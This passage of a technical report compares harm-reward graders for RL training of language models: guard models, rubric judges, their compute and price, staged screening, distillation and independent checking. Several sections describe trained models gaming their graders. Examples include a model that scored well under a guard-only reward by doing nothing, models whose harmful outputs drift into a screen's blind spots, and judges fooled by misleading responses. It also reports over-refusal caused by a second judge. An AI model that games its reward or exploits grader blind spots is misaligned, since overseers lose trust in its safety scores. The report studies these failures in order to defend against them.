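| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | Training failed | 28.2% |

On Qwen3-8B, the checklist was clearly better, and the model's general ability to use tools was about the same with either reward. On Qwen3-14B, the checklist's advantage shrank to three points. The GLM model trained with the guard repeated text or failed to call tools at all, and two more runs with new random seeds failed in the same ways. The guard gave no reward for completing the task, so a model that did nothing could still score well.

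Ordinary code scored every criterion in the checklist runs except whether the model had refused, so these runs don't test a prompted judge. Code can check whether a model called a particular tool, but not whether a paragraph about explosives gives away too much. The checklist also specified what counted as good behaviour on each task, which the guard had to infer. A much cruder set of coded rules, which checked only for refusals and the use of safe tools, slightly outperformed the guard on both Qwen models. Much of the guard's disadvantage may therefore come from giving a single verdict on a whole sequence of actions, with no information about what the task required.

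## What does a reward call cost, and how much does it slow training?

A small guard model adds very little to the cost of most training runs. A large prompted judge can add a few percent or multiply the cost many times, depending on how many questions it answers about each response, how much text it generates and how large the trained model is. The delay to training depends only partly on this cost, because software can run much of the grading alongside other work.

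### Counting the operations

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each token it reads or writes. The number of operations needed to grade a whole run is therefore roughly

$$C = n \times k \times 2P \times (t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{written}})$$

where $n$ is the number of responses (responses per step times steps), $k$ is the number of reward calls per response, $P$ is the number of parameters the grader uses for each token, and the two $t$ terms are the tokens it reads and writes per call. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but that matters little for short texts.

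A guard with 1 billion parameters that reads 1,000 tokens, including its template, the request and the response, uses 2 × 10¹² operations to grade one response. Its verdict is a single token, so generating it adds almost no computation.

A rule-based reward increases both $k$ and $P$. Mu and colleagues use 15 propositions for a hard refusal, 18 for a soft one and 13 for an allowed request, plus five class probabilities that need no calls of their own. If a grader has 100 billion active parameters, a figure chosen for illustration, and answers 15 questions in separate calls of 1,000 tokens, it uses 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per response, 1,500 times as many as the guard. The grader's size accounts for a factor of 100 and the number of questions for a factor of 15. Real calls were probably longer than 1,000 tokens, because each prompt also held a policy description and solved examples.

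The number of operations per token depends on active parameters, and many large models now use only a small share of their parameters for any one token. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a run with gpt-oss-120b as the judge and lists the model at 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active per token. The judge therefore needs about five times as many operations per token as a 1-billion-parameter guard, rather than 117 times, but all its parameters still have to fit in memory.

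### Asking 15 questions for less

Most of the text in those 15 calls is the same. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 tokens are the policy, the request and the response, and the other 100 are the question. The software that runs the grader can store its intermediate results for the first 900 tokens and reuse them for the next question, but only if every prompt begins with the same text. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a judge prompt designed for this reuse, which puts the conversation first and the grading criteria last. If a prompt opens with examples specific to its question, the software can't reuse its results for the response, but it can reuse its results for those examples with every response in the run.

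The developer can also put all 15 questions in one call. The table shows what each choice does to the example.

| Grader and method | Tokens per response | Operations | Multiple of the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B guard, one verdict | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹² | 1 |
| 100B, 15 calls, nothing reused | 15,000 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1,500 |
| 100B, 15 calls, shared text reused | 2,400 | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 240 |
| 100B, one call with 15 questions | about 2,400 | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 240 |
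| The same, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning | about 3,400 | 6.8 × 10¹⁴ | 340 |
| 100B, 15 calls, text reused, 1,000 tokens of reasoning in each | 17,400 | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,740 |

Reusing text saves a factor of six, and reasoning separately about every question more than cancels the saving.

Judging all the criteria in a single call may be less accurate than judging each one separately. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of judges on instruction-following, found them more reliable when they judged one criterion per call and when they reasoned first, and notes that both add cost and delay. But the loss can be small. In *MatrixReward* (2026), a judge compared responses in pairs, with 28 pairs in each group of eight responses. Judging each criterion separately took 112 calls per group and 2.00 billion tokens over the run. Judging all the criteria together took 28 calls and 0.52 billion tokens, and the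 trained model's average on four benchmarks fell only from 63.0 to 62.2. These were open-ended writing tasks, and the rules in a harm reward might interact more.

Comparing pairs takes a lot of compute because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. When Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale switched from scoring single responses to comparing pairs, training took about six times as long on the same hardware.

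### Prices in late 2026

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the cost of several graders in September and October. They list these prices per million tokens:

| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 |
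| Jev | $0.042 | Free |
| Perplexity's Decider | $0.02 | Free |

OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than the two in the top row. Repeated input costs a tenth of the normal input price on Gemini 3.1 Pro and a thirtieth on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last two models return probabilities instead of text. Their prices give a rough idea of what a hosted classifier costs, though they aren't guard models.

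Lee and colleagues' small training run produced 76,800 responses. With the token counts from the example above, grading all of them would cost about this much:

| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 15 calls, nothing reused | $2,320 | $765 |
| 15 calls, shared text reused | $575 | $145 |
| One call with 15 questions | $415 | $130 |
| The same, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning | $1,335 | $280 |
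| 15 calls, text reused, 1,000 tokens of reasoning in each | $14,400 | $2,425 |

The rows with reasoning are often the realistic ones. On the tests with graded scales, the judges that Rao and Callison-Burch left at their default settings wrote about 90 tokens of reasoning per verdict for GPT-5.6 Luna, 680 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 810 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 325 times as much as Jev for the same 5,003 verdicts, though its price for reading is only 18 times as high, because of reasoning and repeated reading.

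A self-run guard would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations for the whole run. Assuming a rented GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $3 an hour, the work would take under seven minutes and cost about 32 cents. At the prices of the Decider and Jev, judging every response once would cost between $1.50 and $3.25, in line with the roughly $2 that Lee and colleagues paid.

Jev and the Decider also take all the criteria for a response in one request, so asking 15 questions per response would cost about $4 on the Decider and $8 on Jev. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, each was significantly less accurate than the cheaper general models in at most six of 27 comparisons. The tests covered material such as chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies about health, so they don't show whether the result holds for judging harm.

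Long responses raise all these figures. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending $130.06 on 5,586 single-criterion verdicts on long research reports, or 2.3 cents each. At that rate, 15 verdicts on each of 76,800 responses would cost almost $27,000. Most of the $130.06 went to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cost about six times as much as the other judge, Gemini 3 Flash.

These prices will change. If they fall, only a developer who keeps the same judge will get the full saving. A developer who switches to the newest judge each year, perhaps because the models being trained get stronger and better at gaming old judges, may save much less. Running the trained model would probably get cheaper too, so grading might remain the same share of the total cost.

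### How long a step takes

Suppose generating the responses takes 120 seconds and the update takes 60. If the grader starts when the last response is finished and takes 5 seconds, the step takes 185 seconds. If the grader takes 90 seconds, the step takes 270, which is 46% longer. Over 300 steps, the slower grader increases the total time from 15.4 hours to 22.5.

Batching, or grading many responses together, is the simplest way to cut that time. A GPU has to fetch the grader's parameters from memory each time it writes a token, and one fetch can serve every response in the batch. Batching therefore helps most with graders that write out reasoning. Batching takes extra memory for each response, and a verdict may arrive later than if its response were graded alone.

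A hosted grader's limit on requests can matter more than its speed. Perplexity allowed Rao and Callison-Burch ten requests per second. At that rate, a step with 256 responses needs at least 26 seconds if each request carries all 15 questions, and more than six minutes if each question is a separate request. In the *RubricEM* (2026) run, each batch needed 256 calls to score responses and another 32 to write grading criteria. The team used four eight-GPU machines for the first week but only two for the remaining 13 days, because the hosted models were the bottleneck.

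### Grading responses as they finish

A grader can score the short responses while the trained model is still writing the long ones. This saves time because most responses are ready long before the last one. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task and found that three quarters of the responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, while the longest reached 16,000. In the example, if the slow grader has only 10 of its 90 seconds of work left when the last response is finished, the step takes 190 seconds instead of 270.

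Weng, Hu and colleagues measured the effect in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026). Their reward resembles a rule-based one, with a judge that checks each criterion separately and also gives an overall score. They ran the judge on separate hardware and averaged over 100 steps:

| Reward | Generation and grading | Rest of the step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded rules only | 154 s | 159 s | 313 s |
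| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, after generation | 403 s | 160 s | 563 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, during generation | 291 s | 158 s | 449 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, during generation | 179 s | 158 s | 337 s |

In the second row, grading took 247 seconds, or 44% of the step. Overlapping it with generation hid less than half of that time. It could not have hidden all of it, because generation lasted only 156 seconds.

Changing the judge saved more time than changing the schedule. The "A3B" in both names means that about 3 billion parameters are active per token, so by the formula the judges should need similar compute if they read and write similar amounts. But the older judge added 24 seconds to the step and the newer one added 136. Weng and colleagues attribute the gap to the older judge's greater efficiency but don't break it down. One judge may write more than the other, or the software may run one less efficiently.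 A developer should therefore time a judge instead of relying on its parameter count. The faster judge was also less accurate. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a grader prefers the better response, the full reward scored 78.1 with the older judge and 85.1 with the newer one, though the scores on the safety questions were closer, at 90.4 and 92.2.

Other systems take the overlap further. *OPPO* (2025) sends each response to the reward model in pieces, so the model has already processed nearly all of it when the last token arrives. This suits a guard, which spends almost all its compute on processing input, but a reasoning judge still has to generate its reasoning afterwards. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports that, for agents that operate a computer, overlap cut the time per round of interaction from 18.3 seconds to 7.9.

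Grading some responses while others are still being generated requires enough hardware to run both the grader and the trained model. Sharing GPUs leaves less memory for each and slows generation, while with separate GPUs the developer pays for the grader's even when they're idle.

### Training on slightly old responses

A developer can remove the wait by letting the model generate its next batch before it has been updated on the previous one. If generation, grading and updating each have their own hardware, the time between finished batches equals the time the slowest stage takes. In the example, a batch finishes every 120 seconds, whether grading takes 5 seconds or 90.

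The drawback is that training uses responses from an older version of the model, and a slow grader makes them older. With 5 seconds of grading, the update from the first batch finishes 185 seconds after the start, before the third batch begins at 240 seconds. With 90 seconds of grading, that update finishes at 270 seconds, so the third batch begins without it and its responses are two updates old instead of one.

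Researchers disagree about how much training on old responses matters. Gao and colleagues say it often lowers accuracy and stability, so many developers avoid it. They were presenting a system that keeps responses fresh, so they had an interest in the comparison. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards*, trained a model on maths with the stages run in sequence and with them overlapping, and found almost the same accuracy after the same number of steps. Neither group tested a harm reward.

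### Paying for GPUs that wait

Liu and colleagues trained each model on four machines with eight A100 GPUs each, and reserved four more such machines for the reasoning judge, even though it was small. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or six minutes per step. That comes to about 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them reserved for grading.

The judge had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, but at its highest setting it wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per verdict. The trained models' responses could be at most 2,048 tokens long. The team limited its reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters because larger ones would have needed too much compute to train and run. Shorter reasoning would have used less compute, but it made gaming worse.

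GPUs reserved for grading are often idle. Gao and colleagues found that a GPU running a 7-billion-parameter judge used about 23% of its computing capacity on average during one run. *RollArt* (2025), by some of the same researchers, reports 7.4% for four GPUs that served a 7-billion-parameter reward model beside 28 that generated responses. At 7.4%, each unit of grading costs more than 13 times what it would on a fully used GPU.

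The 32-cent estimate for a guard has the same problem. The guard needs less than seven minutes of computing in total, but a GPU reserved for it throughout a 15-hour run would cost about $46. It makes more sense to put the guard on the training GPUs, where it would take up little room. Fedorov and colleagues report 2.8 GB for the uncompressed Llama Guard 3 1B.

Larger judges need other solutions. Gao and colleagues keep most of the judge's layers in ordinary memory and stream them to the training GPUs as needed. *RollArt* proposes renting grading capacity only when it is needed. Zhao and colleagues move GPUs between generation, grading and updating during a run. Each move takes one to nine seconds, depending on the model. Their judges could write up to 20,000 tokens about a response, more than the 15,000 allowed for the model being trained. On 128 GPUs, this method processed 1.5 to 1.95 times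 as many tokens per second as keeping the GPUs in fixed groups.

The total time spent grading can differ widely from the delay it adds to training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Xie, Zhao and colleagues compared two graders in otherwise identical runs. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts used 25 hours of judging time. A probe, a small classifier attached to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, used 2.3 hours, and the model trained with it scored higher on a science benchmark. Training sped up by a smaller factor, because the grading calls ran in parallel and the other stages took as long as before.

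In the search-agent study with gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, adding the judge increased GPU use more than training time. Training time rose 33%, from 8.8 hours to 11.7. The judge also required a fifth GPU, so total use rose 66%, from 35 GPU-hours to 58.5.

OpenAI said in 2025 that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. This much-quoted figure refers to Safety Reasoner, the policy-reading classifier, checking content in products already in use. It does not measure what grading adds to training.

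### When grading is cheap enough to ignore

Grading cost should be compared with the cost of the rest of the run. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the trained model, and learning from it takes about six more. Consider two runs:

- In the small run, a model with 8 billion parameters handles 700 tokens per response, including the prompt. Apart from grading, that takes about 4.5 × 10¹³ operations.
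- In the large run, a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10,000 tokens per response, most of it reasoning. That takes about 8 × 10¹⁵.

The next table shows how much each grader from the earlier example would add, assuming its input is only the request and the final answer.

| Grader | Added to the small run | Added to the large run |
|---|---|---|
| 1B guard | 4% | 0.03% |
| 100B, one call with 15 questions | 11 times the rest | 6% |
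| 100B, 15 calls, nothing reused | 67 times the rest | 38% |
| 100B, 15 calls with reasoning | 78 times the rest | 44% |

For the small run, saving compute is a good reason to choose a guard or another classifier that needs little of it. For the large run, the difference between a guard and a well-organised large judge is 6% of the compute on prompts that need a harm score, or about 0.6% overall if those are a tenth of all prompts.

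Measured times support the same conclusion for models that write at length. *Laminar* (2025) reports that generation took up to 83.1% of the total time on reasoning tasks, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 81% and 87% for two models. Gao and colleagues found that grading took 7% of each step and generation 71% when a 7-billion-parameter judge graded a 14-billion-parameter model in training. The 44% that Weng and colleagues measured is an exception, from a judge that checked many criteria one after another.

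Grading can become expensive again, even in a large run, if the judge reasons at length on every question or if the trained model's reasoning is graded as well as its answer, as the Qwen team did with its guard-only reward. Grading the reasoning would give a guard 10 times as much to read, which is still cheap, but a large judge with 15 separate calls would then cost more than the rest of the run.

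When grading adds only 6% to the cost of a training run, the grader's accuracy matters far more than its price. If the model learns to game a cheaper grader and the developer has to repeat the run, the repeat costs about as much as grading 17 runs with the better grader.

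## Can large and small graders be combined?

Large and small graders can be combined in at least three ways. A small grader can select which responses a large one reviews, a large grader can label the data that a small one is trained on, or one grader can supply the harm reward while another checks the trained model. None of these methods catches harm that both graders miss, and graders tend to miss the same things.

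### Screening

In products already in use, OpenAI screens content about biology and self-harm in two steps. Small, fast classifiers pick out content on these subjects, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it against a detailed set of categories. The classifiers have high recall but produce more false positives as a result. A false positive only leads to an unnecessary review, because Safety Reasoner makes the final judgement.

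The same arrangement could supply a harm reward. Suppose a trained model writes 10,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful, and a guard model flags 8% of them, or 800. The large grader costs 1,000 times as much per response as the guard. In units of one guard call, the costs are:

$$\text{Screening: } 10{,}000 + 800 \times 1{,}000 = 810{,}000 \qquad \text{Large grader alone: } 10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

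Screening costs about 8% as much. If the guard catches 90% of the harmful responses and the large grader catches 95% of those it sees, together they catch 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%, or 171 of the 200. The total can't exceed the guard's 90%, however good the large grader is.

The large grader also removes false alarms. Of the guard's 800 flags, 620 are on harmless responses, so 22.5% are correct. In a human-labelled sample that Lee and colleagues collected, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged 8 of the 31 harmless responses that the cheaper grader Jev had graded with low confidence. At that rate, 160 of the 620 false alarms would remain, and 52% of the final flags would be correct. This gain in precision could matter more than the saving for a tail-risk objective.

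The saving depends on how much cheaper the screen is than the second grader. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built to block dangerous chatbot output. The first classifier, which acts as the screen, costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. The average cost is therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the second classifier alone would cost. The screen accounts for 77% of that average, compared with just over 1% in the example above. Anthropic later replaced the screen with a linear probe on the chatbot's internal activations and added a probe to the second stage. The new system cost an eighth as much.

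### What happens when a model trains against a screen

During training, a harmful response that the guard flags usually gets a low score, while one it misses gets full marks for safety. Suppose the guard catches 180 of 200 harmful responses, and training eliminates nine tenths of those but none of the 20 it misses. The guard now catches 18 of the 38 that remain, so its recall has fallen from 90% to 47% even though the guard hasn't changed. If the missed responses also score well for helpfulness, they may become more common.

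Lee and colleagues trained models with Jev's probability as the harm reward and used Qwen3Guard to identify harmful responses. In one Llama run, the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose from 12.5% to 32.1%. But these missed responses fell from 1.74% to 1.30% of all responses to harmful prompts, because harmful responses became rarer overall. A developer who tracked only the share would have thought that training was making the problem worse.

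A developer can find out what a screen misses by sending a random sample of the unflagged responses to the large grader. In the example, a 5% sample of the 9,200 unflagged responses is 460 reviews, which raises the total cost from about 8% to 13% of the cost of grading everything. The sample would contain one of the 20 missed responses on average, and often none, so a single batch reveals little. If missed responses rose to 100, the sample would contain about five. The large grader might also wrongly flag a few harmless responses, so a person should read whatever it flags.

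The sample has to bypass the guard, because statistics based on the guard's own flags can't reveal its misses. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) showed this with school maths. A model with 7 billion parameters answered problems, GPT-4o-mini accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the answer key, and the 7B model then trained on corrected versions of the rejected answers. The error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3% when measured by GPT-4o-mini, but ranged from 14% to 32% when measured against the answer key. The gap is large, though it comes from a single run of ordinary fine-tuning.

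The same study suggests that a fixed screen may get worse as the trained model gets better. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion, presumably because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing.

### Staged graders inside training

Most evidence on staged graders comes from deployed systems or fixed tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* and OpenAI's account describe deployed systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a low-compute probe that passes cases that score between two thresholds to a prompted language model. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) tests a guard with 147 million parameters that passes uncertain cases to one with 8 billion. When the share of responses passed on rose from 35% to 58%, the pair's F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 65.0 to 70.2.

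These last two systems select cases by uncertainty, so they also send doubtful "safe" verdicts for review. A screen that forwards only flagged responses accepts every "safe" verdict.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used such a rule during online training, though for general helpfulness. Their 8-billion-parameter reward model compares two responses and also estimates how much the pair differs from its training data. When that estimate exceeds a threshold, the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 compares them instead. They also tried sending DeepSeek-R1 about the same number of pairs, chosen at random. The table shows the trained models' win rates on Arena-Hard.

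| Comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| 6–7% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Choosing by uncertainty did better each time, but the gains were small. Two of the three random runs did worse than using no large judge, so chance may explain some of the differences.

The benefit for a harm reward could be smaller still. On a fixed test, sending 44% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy on maths from 59.5% to 83.5%, but on safety only from 91.2% to 92.7%. The safety gain was small because DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.0%, barely above the accuracy without it. Uncertain comparisons also took longer to judge. On another test, sending 24% of comparisons took 540 seconds when they were selected for uncertainty, compared with 361 seconds when they were selected at random.

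Lee and colleagues appear to have run the only published test of a staged grader as a harm reward. Jev scored every response, and GPT-4o-mini graded those where Jev's confidence in its verdict was below 93%. Each cell below gives the results of two runs.

| Trained model and reward | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 28.7% | 28.7% |
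| Llama-3.1-8B, Jev alone | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Jev and GPT-4o-mini | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 24.0% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Jev alone | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Jev and GPT-4o-mini | 6.0%, 23.7% | 74.3%, 17.7% |

Adding GPT-4o-mini did not clearly make either model safer, and it raised over-refusal in both Llama runs. One Qwen run ended almost where it started.

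GPT-4o-mini's false alarms probably contributed to the over-refusal. In the human-labelled sample, it caught 7 of the 9 harmful responses that Jev was unsure about, but also flagged 18 of the 31 harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged only 8 of the same 31, which suggests that a newer judge would cause less over-refusal, though nobody has trained a model using Jev and GPT-5.6 Sol together.

A better second judge would still miss the harmful responses that Jev confidently passes, because it never receives them. Lee and colleagues could have sent more responses for review by raising Jev's confidence threshold. On a fixed test, raising it from 93% to 99% cut the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed from 11.2% to 1.9%. But it also raised the share of responses needing review from 19.4% to 63%, which gives up most of the saving.

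Adding a second grader can also help little because it repeats the first one's mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's most confident errors in grading essays, dialogues and other text unrelated to harm. The cheaper general models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% if their errors were independent. Even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers, running Jev before one of these models beat the best single grader by at most 2.7 percentage points.

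### Teaching a small grader with a large one's labels

In distillation, large models label examples in advance and a small grader learns from the labels. The developer pays to run the large models only once, for the labelling, and each later reward call costs only as much as running the small grader.

Qwen3Guard was trained partly on labels that larger Qwen models had voted on. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an F1 score above 0.9 for these labels on human-labelled examples.

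That is a good score, but it still allows many errors. If precision and recall were both 90% and half the examples were unsafe, one label in ten would be wrong. The later clean-up by Qwen3-32B raised the 4-billion-parameter guard's average F1 on responses by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

Wrong labels matter more when they follow a pattern. If the large models mislabel 5% of examples at random, the guard still trains on many similar examples with correct labels, so it mostly learns the right rule and may even become more accurate than its labels. But if the large models always pass a certain kind of dangerous chemistry answer, the guard learns to label such answers safe. Voting among the large models removes only the errors they don't share, and models from one family probably share more.

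A model that trains against the guard can then exploit the inherited errors as well as any caused by the guard's small size. Checking the guard against the large model that supplied its labels won't reveal the inherited errors, because both make the same mistakes. In the experiments at Meta and Yale, gpt-oss-120b was the teacher for the reasoning judges, and both it and the judges gave high scores to the same misleading responses.

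*ShieldGemma* explains that Gemini wrote most of the raw examples for Google's guard model, working from lists of harms, topics and formats such as emails and tweets. Google then asked one model to suggest how to make the examples harder or more varied, and another to write more from those suggestions. Gemini sometimes wrote a harmless example when asked for a harmful one, so Google had human raters label the examples rather than assuming they matched the instructions.

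ShieldGemma therefore doesn't inherit Gemini's judgements about what is harmful, but its training data can have gaps where Gemini's output did. If Gemini never produced a certain kind of harmful response, the raters couldn't label it. Choosing mostly examples that an earlier model found difficult to classify could leave further gaps, so Google kept 10% of the examples that model classified with high confidence, in case it was wrong.

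People's mistakes can spread too. To make the guard model fairer, Google copied examples, swapped one identity term for another, such as a different religion, and gave each copy the original's label. People removed bad copies, but if an original label was wrong and nobody noticed, its copies would have the same error.

Distillation doesn't always take less computation than using the large grader directly. Labelling 1.19 million examples, the number used to train Qwen3Guard, takes as many verdicts as grading 15 of Lee and colleagues' small training runs, and having several models vote on each label multiplies that by the number of models. A guard can learn from far fewer examples, though, as ShieldGemma did with 10,500.

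### Training with one grader and checking with another

A model that has learned to exploit a grader will get high scores from that grader. The Qwen team therefore used Qwen3Guard to grade Qwen3-4B during training but measured its safety with WildGuard and Qwen3-235B. The verdicts of these two graders differed widely on the model trained with the hybrid reward.

A second grader helps only as far as its errors differ from the first one's. Suppose the training grader passes all 100 harmful responses that remain after training. A checker that misses 11% of all harmful responses would find 89 of them if the two graders' errors were unrelated. Lee and colleagues measured the overlap on human-labelled responses. Llama Guard 3 8B confidently passed 10.9% of all harmful responses, but it confidently passed 15 of the 30 that Jev had confidently passed. At that rate, the checker would find at most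 50 of the 100. WildGuard confidently passed 16 of the same 30.

By this standard, Qwen3-235B was not a fully independent check, because a version of the same model had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. Qwen3-235B still rated more of the responses unsafe than WildGuard, which came from a separate project. A related checker can therefore find problems, perhaps because it is larger or applies a stricter standard, but a safe rating from it is weaker evidence than one from an independent checker.

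Graders that work from different information may share fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separately trained classifier detected partly different signals, and that combining them could work better than using either alone. Their evidence comes from deployment, where the model the probe reads stays fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the trained model's activations, so a probe that reads them might need retraining during the run.

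Using two checkers also doesn't show which is right when they disagree. Lee and colleagues used both Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, and agreement between them was only 0.56 to 0.62 by Cohen's kappa. Compared with the final human labels, the two checkers overstated how often Jev confidently passed harmful content by a factor of seven to nine.

People also need to read responses that every grader passed, since automated checks can't reveal errors that all the graders share. Lee and colleagues had people read 98 responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had labeled safe, and estimated from them that about 0.1% of such responses were harmful. Refusals made up 94.5% of the responses this estimate covers, but only 15 of the 98 that people read. A sample of 15 refusals could easily miss a rare one followed by harmful content, which is the pattern that WildGuard misclassified.
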